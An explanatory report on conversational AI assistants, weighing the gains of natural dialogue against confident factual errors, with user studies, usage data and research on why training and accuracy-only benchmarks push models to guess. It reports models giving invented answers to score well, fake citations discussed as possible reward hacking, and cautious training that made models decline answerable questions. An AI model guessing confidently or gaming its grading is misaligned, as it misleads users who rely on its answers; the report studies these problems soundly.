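# Conversational AI assistants: the benefits of natural dialogue weighed against confident factual errors

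## What is a conversational assistant, and what is a confident error?

A conversational assistant is a computer program that takes requests and answers them in everyday language, usually over several turns. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples, but conversational programs are much older. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in what a person typed and sent back a stock reply, or a remark with no content if it found none. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) recount in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that this very simple program fooled many people into believing it was human.

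Today's assistants are large language models, which are statistical models of text. Their developers have trained them further to follow requests and answer in dialogue. Much of what these assistants write is true, but some of it is false, and the false parts often read exactly like the true ones.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "cheese" a tiny one. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can choose at random among the most likely few, which makes the prose more varied but also means the same question can get different answers. In a dialogue, the text so far includes what both sides have written, so an assistant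 can interpret a follow-up such as "and in winter?".

These probabilities come from pretraining. Training software goes through an enormous body of text and, at each point, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that came next slightly more probable. GPT-3, the model OpenAI built its first assistants from, had 175 billion parameters. Nobody labels the sentences in the training text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text contains only positive examples of fluent language, and that the errors that remain after pretraining tend to be factual because spelling follows regular patterns while facts such as a stranger's birthday do not.

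A pretrained model is not yet much of an assistant, because it continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always a response to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives some examples, selected to illustrate this. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. Both outputs are reasonable guesses at what might follow such a line on a web page, but neither helps the person asking.

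Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, closed much of this gap with a model they called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
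3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and further training shifted the first model towards answers that scored well. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from where step 1 had left it.

The first step is instruction training. The second and third together are preference training. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and training fits those numbers so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

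P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Raters are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and they should prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 88% of comparisons when the gap is 2. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice and reward it.

Ouyang and colleagues asked the raters who compared responses to work out what the prompt's writer wanted, and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these goals conflicted, raters prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They had not written most of the prompts, so they usually had to guess the writer's intent. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

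The improvement was still large. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Some of the gain was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The results are less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues say in their summary that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their detailed results they describe the improvement as small, though significant, and the smallest model got slightly worse.

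ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI trained it with the same methods, and added conversations in which human trainers had played both the user and the assistant. In the launch notice, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Preference training had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Human demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the right response depends on what information the model has, but trainers write from their own knowledge. If a trainer confidently names an obscure author and the model lacks that fact, it may learn to give a name even when it has no basis for one.

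The notice warned of plausible but incorrect answers from the first day, and it listed other faults too. The model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. When a request was ambiguous, it usually guessed what the user meant, though ideally it would have asked. OpenAI has since added a line to the page saying that ChatGPT has changed substantially. The error rates of 2022 are no guide to those of current assistants.

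### Four qualities that can come apart

People often call an assistant's answer "good" without saying which of at least four qualities they mean. *Fluency* is how smooth, grammatical and natural the text is, whether or not it is true. *Following the user's intent* means doing what the person wanted, including what they left unsaid. *Warmth* is how much the wording leads users to infer friendly intent. *Accuracy* is whether the statements are true.

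Suppose someone types "whats the capital of australia, need it for a quiz, one line pls". Each of the four invented answers below lacks exactly one of the qualities.

| Answer | Fluent | Follows intent | Warm | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck with the quiz! Capital of Australia, it are Canberra." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Good luck with the quiz! Australia is the world's sixth-largest country by area." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
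| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Good luck with the quiz! The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A reader who knows nothing about Australia can see what is missing from the first three answers but cannot detect the fault in the fourth from its text alone.

The last answer arguably fails on intent too, since nobody asking for a capital city wants the wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues do count truthfulness among a user's implicit intentions, but they had raters mark "fails to follow the instruction" and "hallucination" as separate items. The separation is worth keeping because a person can usually tell whether an answer follows the instruction just by reading it, but often can't tell that way whether it contains a hallucination.

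Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The answer is fluent and addresses the question, but the experts do not exist.

The four can still be related in practice. The training that made InstructGPT better at following requests also reduced how often it made things up. Warmth was not on the raters' checklist, and whether training for it reduces accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

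### Confident errors and related terms

A *confident error* is a false statement given with no sign of doubt. "Confident" here describes the wording, not a state of mind. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 article, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong and all stated with confidence. The sock answer is harder to classify because it ends with a disclaimer about the lack of hard evidence but presents the experts as real.

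Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use much the same definition, counting a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They don't use fluency as the test because current models are fluent by default, so it would not distinguish confident responses from others. They also argue that confidently worded errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check.

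*Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

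A hedged answer falls between a flat statement and an abstention. It can be judged by its *calibration*, the match between stated or implied confidence and how often the answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains calibration with a weather forecast: if the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, answers that an assistant marks as "90% sure" should be right nine times in ten. Calibration is different from accuracy. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say that it does not know when asked a question in Māori, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. More hedging does not necessarily mean better calibration. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there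 was no way to predict it accurately. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

*Reliance* means acting on an answer or adopting it. It differs from stated trust, since a person can say they distrust the assistant and still paste its answer into an email. *Overreliance* means adopting a wrong answer. Confident errors are a practical problem because an answer's wording affects how much users rely on it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes the risk as arising when users believe false content, "often due to the confident nature of the response", and then act on it or pass it on. Its example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

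### The dispute over "hallucination"

A confident error is usually called a "hallucination", though quite a few people dislike the term. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object that a language model has no sensory experiences, so it cannot mistake one for reality. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising them as false or intending to deceive, but concede that it is less familiar and less evocative. NIST also uses "confabulation", and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to machines.

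"Confabulation" has no settled meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist however one rephrases the question. They would call the sotorasib case a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that some equivalent prompt corrects.

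Three philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argue that ChatGPT's output should be called "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who are indifferent to the truth, from liars, who keep track of it in order to hide it. In their Scientific American article for general readers, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing humanlike text rather than to represent the world, so a false answer is not a malfunction. On this view, the label applies even when the answer is true.

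I think this description fits a bare text predictor better than it fits an assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to take truthfulness into account, and the rate of made-up material roughly halved. But the training rewarded what raters believed to be true, and OpenAI admitted when it launched ChatGPT that this stage of training had no source of truth. The resulting assistant is not entirely indifferent to the truth, but it would be too generous to say that it aims at it.

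Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that the argument is incoherent and has implausible implications. He also presents evidence that the rhetoric is counterproductive in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce harm from these tools.

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three metaphors. They argue that hallucination belongs to perception, while a chatbot's output is a product of language, and that confabulation, in its memory-related sense, requires a personal past to misremember. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) takes a similar view of confabulation, arguing that people and models resemble each other in observable behaviour but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. Pantsar and Fabry also ask what anyone would lose by dropping mental metaphors altogether.

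The choice of term affects what users expect and what researchers count. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional malfunction in an otherwise accurate system, while "bullshit" suggests that users need to check every answer, including the true ones. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. If a study also counts expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, an assistant that says it doesn't know scores no better than one that gives a confident wrong answer. Of the 24 authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate confident errors from expressions of uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so.

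This report uses the term "confident error" because readers can identify one by comparing an answer's wording with the facts, without first determining what happens inside the model. "Hallucination" appears only in quotations and the names of published measures.

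## What do users gain from an assistant that converses naturally?

Most obviously, users can ask questions in their own words. A search engine works best with a few well-chosen terms, so a person with a complicated question has to break it up. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a car with plenty of cargo space that is still short enough to park easily. With a search engine, that person might type "jeep wrangler total cargo space", then "jeep wrangler length", repeat both searches for another car and work out the ratios by hand. With an assistant, they can ask in one sentence which of the two cars has more cargo space for its length.

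### One question instead of several searches

Spatharioti and colleagues turned this example into an experiment in spring 2023. They asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two cars, five times. Some participants used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced OpenAI model available to outside developers. The tool answered in prose but had no memory of earlier questions, so the experiment tested plain-language questions and direct answers but not back-and-forth conversation.

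People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. They also rated the experience more enjoyable, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1. On the first four choices, where the model's figures were usually right, they chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with about 92% for the search group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

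For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong. The model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the space with the seats folded down. Of the people using the AI tool, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

The tool's convenience was closely connected to the errors people made. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question on that last task, and 23 of them got a wrong answer and followed it. Most of those 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got accurate answers and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer checked the figure. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

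The 47% comes from an old model and an error the researchers chose. It shows how people behaved when the answer was wrong, but not how often answers are wrong.

People can also choose more accurately with a conversational assistant than with a search engine, at least when the facts are hard to find. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks. The ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. On the theme parks, the harder task, 59% of them found the best option, compared with 39% of the Google users. But about four in ten ChatGPT users still chose the wrong park, and across the experiment only 12% of ChatGPT users visited an outside website, compared with 73% of Google users. Participants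 nevertheless said they would rather use Google in future, partly out of habit.

The choice between a conversational assistant and a search engine is less stark than it was. Spatharioti and colleagues note that by the end of 2023, the two search engines with over 90% of the market both offered free AI-based search.

### Repairing a vague request

Search also requires people to know what their problem is called. Suppose someone types to an assistant, "what do i use so my shelf doesnt fall off the wall". The assistant guesses that the wall is brick and recommends screws with plastic plugs. When the person replies, "sounds hollow when i knock", the assistant says the wall is probably plasterboard and suggests hollow-wall anchors. The person adds, "its for books, maybe 30 kilos", and the assistant now recommends screwing the brackets into the studs, the upright timbers behind the board, because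 the board alone may not hold that weight.

A keyword search such as "heavy bookshelf plasterboard studs" would probably have found the same advice. But the person would have needed to realise that the weight mattered and to know the words "plasterboard" and "studs", neither of which appeared in the three messages. A patient searcher could learn the vocabulary from the first page of results and try again, so the conversation mostly saves effort.

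The shelf exchange went well only because the assistant dropped its first guess. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models often fail to do this. The researchers split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

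One of their examples is a maths problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the melting comes last, and an assistant that answers before then will say three hours. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The assistant has to abandon its earlier answer to reach the right one.

Across 15 models, the average score fell from 90% when the model had the whole instruction at once to 65% when the same information arrived over several turns. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much larger. Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to offer a finished solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on what they had already written.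 The researchers expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, which always supplied enough information by the end.

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse over several turns. They trained small models to respond to information scattered across turns as they would to a complete request, and recovered 92% to 100% of the single-turn performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it rather than to a lack of ability, and their method also reduced the drop. The weakness therefore looks fixable. In the meantime, a user whose conversation has gone wrong can start a new one and put all the details in the first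 message.

### When the assistant asks first

An assistant could also avoid the wrong guess by asking what the wall is made of before recommending anything. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted that the model usually guessed instead. Assistants now ask more often. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users.

The researchers gave 180 participants three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. The recommendations were prepared in advance, and two of the three each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but a participant who preferred to install it themselves might be recommended a lock that suited that preference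 and took two weeks to deliver.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the questions made the recommendations fit people's tastes better. The share of answers people wanted to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But acceptance of wrong answers rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones, so the questions did not make people better at telling the two apart.

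People were also more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with an error there and 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard a point as settled once they have discussed it and seen their preference reflected in the answer. The groups relied on the assistant to different degrees but reported almost the same trust in it.

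The errors in this experiment were broken requirements, which participants could catch by rereading the task. False facts may be harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement and one identified a factual error. Participants might also have read more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

### Answers for a particular person

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) distinguish facts that are the same for everyone from guidance that depends on who is asking. A runner can look up the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, but a training plan suited to their goals and current fitness may not exist until they ask for it. A reader who gets lost halfway through an explanation can likewise ask for a simpler version, or for an example from a trade they know.

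People writing in a second language benefit because the assistant can usually work out what they mean despite grammar mistakes, correct a draft before they send it, or answer in their first language. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese speakers have increased their share of users the most. These figures show demand, but not whether an answer in Burmese is as accurate as one in English.

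An assistant may matter most to people with little access to an expert. *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China who already used AI for questions about their condition. Twelve lived in rural areas and five had no formal education. Participants rated convenience 9.1 out of 10 on average. One patient said of talking to the AI before an appointment, "I know what exactly to ask my doctor".

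The same patients gave much lower ratings for personalisation (5.6) and psychological support (5.1). They complained of general advice that did not account for their other illnesses, usual diet or budget. An assistant can tailor an answer only to what it knows about the person, and patients may not realise which details matter.

Seven physicians then scored four assistants' answers to 66 questions based on those the patients had asked. Factual explanations averaged 99 out of 120 points, and guidance on medication averaged 88, the lowest of the seven categories. The physicians liked the clear explanations, including one that compared insulin and its receptor to a key and a lock. They thought a newly diagnosed patient who had read such answers would arrive with better questions.

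The physicians did not accept the assistants as a clinical authority. One was happy for patients to bring printed answers to the clinic but objected to an AI telling a patient to adjust their insulin dose. The same physician recalled an answer about metformin, a common diabetes drug, that could look complete to a patient. It covered the side effects but played down the need to stop taking the drug before certain scans.

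Patients and physicians both valued the assistant as what Chen and colleagues call a "pre-visit primer". Both groups' judgements can be right because, as Chen and colleagues point out, patients compared the assistant with having no information, while physicians compared it with proper clinical care. However, the study is small, and the assistants included older models such as GPT-4-turbo. Each question also got a single answer with no follow-up, so the scores reflect the quality of the explanations more than the value of a conversation.

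### What people use assistants for

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom had ties to OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic, so no researcher read the messages. By the end of the period, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information about 24% each. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages over the year.

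OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that the same three topics still led in 2026, by which time more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. Requests to make or analyse images and other media had grown fastest, to 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as they are outside it, where asking is still the largest category. This is the paper's main figure, and it compares two settings rather than showing the shift over time from asking to doing that the title suggests. The data cover only individual accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* notes that they probably understate business and technical use.

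These topics differ in how much harm a false statement can do. The table below roughly orders the uses, starting with those where factual accuracy matters least. The usage figures are from Chatterji and colleagues.

| Use | How common it is | What a factual error does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's own text | About two-thirds of writing requests | Usually little, because the user knows what the text should say |
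| Generating ideas | Part of practical guidance | Little, until the user acts on a bad idea |
| Explaining and advising | Tutoring is about 10% of messages, general how-to advice 8.5% | Can mislead someone who doesn't know the subject |
| Looking up facts | About 24% of messages, up from 14% a year earlier | Makes the answer useless or harmful |

The order has exceptions. Chatterji and colleagues count translation as rewriting, but a person who needs a translation often can't read the result well enough to check it. Someone who writes passable English and asks for a more polite version of an email is much safer than someone who sends a letter in a language they don't know. The harm from an error also varies a lot within a category. A poor explanation of why the sky is blue does less damage than poor advice about hanging a shelf.

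Looking up facts is also the use that gains least from conversation, because the right answer is the same for everyone. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a very close substitute for web search. Yet its share grew by ten percentage points in a year, while the share for writing fell from 36% to 24%. Personal advice gains much more from conversation, but it is harder to check. A runner can check a qualifying time on the marathon's website but has no similar reference for a personal training plan.

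## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

In November 2025, researchers asked three assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and Claude's does not match the letters. None of the assistants said it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

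*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. The paper, published in Nature, develops the argument of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, and three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, records two more answers, both from an older Claude model: "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

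Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them.

### Writing is harder than recognising

Some false answers repeat errors in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce falsehoods even if that text contained no errors. This needs proof because a model could avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its error-free training text. Such a model would fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including sentences that nobody has written yet.

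The proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to mark a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then says:

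error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test, so each of the E errors accounts for 1/(2E) of the questions. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/E, the rule wrongly classifies it as valid, and the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also fail the test by giving a valid statement too low a probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as real text does. When there are few valid statements, they can account for only a little of that probability, so most of the rest goes to falsehoods.

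The first correction, V/E, is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second correction, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small. If it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

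Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule marks every date as an error. The true date makes up half the test, so the rule is wrong 50% of the time. The theorem doubles that rate to 100%, then subtracts V/E, which is 2/364 because "I don't know" also counts as valid, and δ, which is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 99.5%, and it is actually 364/365, or 99.7%.

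### Birthdays, capitals and spelling

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a training text, even though nobody can list them. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

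The number of one-off birthdays indicates how many other birthdays the model has never seen. The model may have memorised every one-off birthday and so get those right.

The word "about" covers a sampling correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is 12 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million, that minimum rises to about 18%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is close to the best possible by describing a calibrated model that remembers every answer it has seen. When it hasn't seen the answer, the model says "I don't know" as often as real text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the share of one-off facts. To do better on facts it has never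 seen, a model has to say "I don't know" more often than the text it learned from, which makes it less calibrated in this sense.

Country capitals are different, because each one appears in the training text many times. Almost none appear only once, so the theorem predicts no particular error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling is easier still, since a model can spell a sentence correctly without having seen it before. The patterns that separate "Greetings. How can I help?" from "Greatings. How kan eye help?" also apply to new sentences, whereas birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one person's from other people's.

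A false answer can read well because almost every sentence in the training text is an example of grammar, while a stranger's birthday might appear in a single obituary. A model can therefore learn how people write "She was born on 3 July" without learning whether the date is right. The sentence would be just as fluent with any other date, so its fluency is very little evidence that this one is correct.

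The trigram models common in the 1980s were less fluent than today's models because they chose each word using only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only "out of" to go on, which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it must get at least half of them wrong. Today's models can use the whole sentence, so they seldom make this mistake. Readers could spot many of the old models' errors from the grammar, but they can't spot a wrong date that way.

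A model can get a fact wrong because it represents a simple rule badly. In a test reported in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The correct answer is 1. One likely reason for the error is that models read tokens rather than letters, so the word is split into pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Reasoning can solve this sort of problem, but it can't supply a fact missing from the model's training data, such as a person's birthday.

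### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the remaining ones persist largely because of how developers measure success. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores less than an abstention, and it scores more on average whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

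Students also guess in exams that do not deduct marks for wrong answers. But people learn outside exams that making up a friend's birthday is embarrassing, whereas models, as Kalai and colleagues put it, are "always in exam mode". OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

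If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. Such penalties are an old idea in human exams, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating them in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses.

Few popular tests have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Two of the nine, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without that option. Another, SWE-bench, grades a model's repair to a computer program as pass or fail. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while a "fair" answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

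These scores influence which training data, methods and finished models developers choose. On SimpleQA, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave many more wrong answers.

The review of benchmarks shows what the tests reward, but it does not show that they caused any particular model's errors. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by changing the reward during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions in two ways. In both, a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong answer −1, but "I don't know" earned −1 in the first and 0 in the second. The table gives the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had no documents to consult.

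| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" scored between right and wrong | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model slightly more accurate but stopped it from abstaining entirely. This happened because the training method samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If an invented answer and "I don't know" both score −1, training doesn't favor one over the other. Under the second reward, "I don't know" scores higher than the invented answer.

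The improvement in the table only slightly reduced the number of correct answers, but the reduction can be much larger. For another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the average error rate across four question sets was 71% under the first reward and 13% under the second. Its share of correct answers was 29% under the first and 19% under the second.

*KARL*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of training, found that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can lead a model to abstain too much. Once every sampled answer is "I don't know", all of them receive the same reward and learning stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

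In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model received the same reward during training for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly. The trained model abstained on 55% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, a large improvement that still left about six in ten attempts wrong.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction about one-off facts. They first trained very simple models, which choose each word based only on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the error rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate rose less than the share of one-off facts because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that share.

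They then trained four small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's assistants, on invented biographies. Models trained on more one-off facts again made more errors. Making a model overconfident about some of the facts it had seen also reduced errors, as the theory would suggest. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut the error rate by about 40%. The same late repetition increased errors in the two GPT-2 models, but repeating examples early in training reduced their errors by 8% to 10%.

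These results support the theory, but only for models far smaller than any current assistant. They are also less independent than they look, because the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Those initials and affiliations match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who developed the theory.

Invented references are harder to explain. A published book or article usually appears in many places, such as library records, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so there should be few one-offs and the theorem gives little reason to expect errors. Yet references have been a prominent source of them. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database. That explanation is plausible, but it was made after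 the fact, and almost any error on a well-documented subject could be attributed to poor representation. This part of the account therefore predicts much less than the part about birthdays.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that training after pretraining is a major reason models state falsehoods with confidence. The experiment put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for the versions that had only been pretrained and 56.7% for the later ones. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in the pretrained ones. These rates may be too high, because the AI judge that searched for each reference sometimes failed to find real ones.

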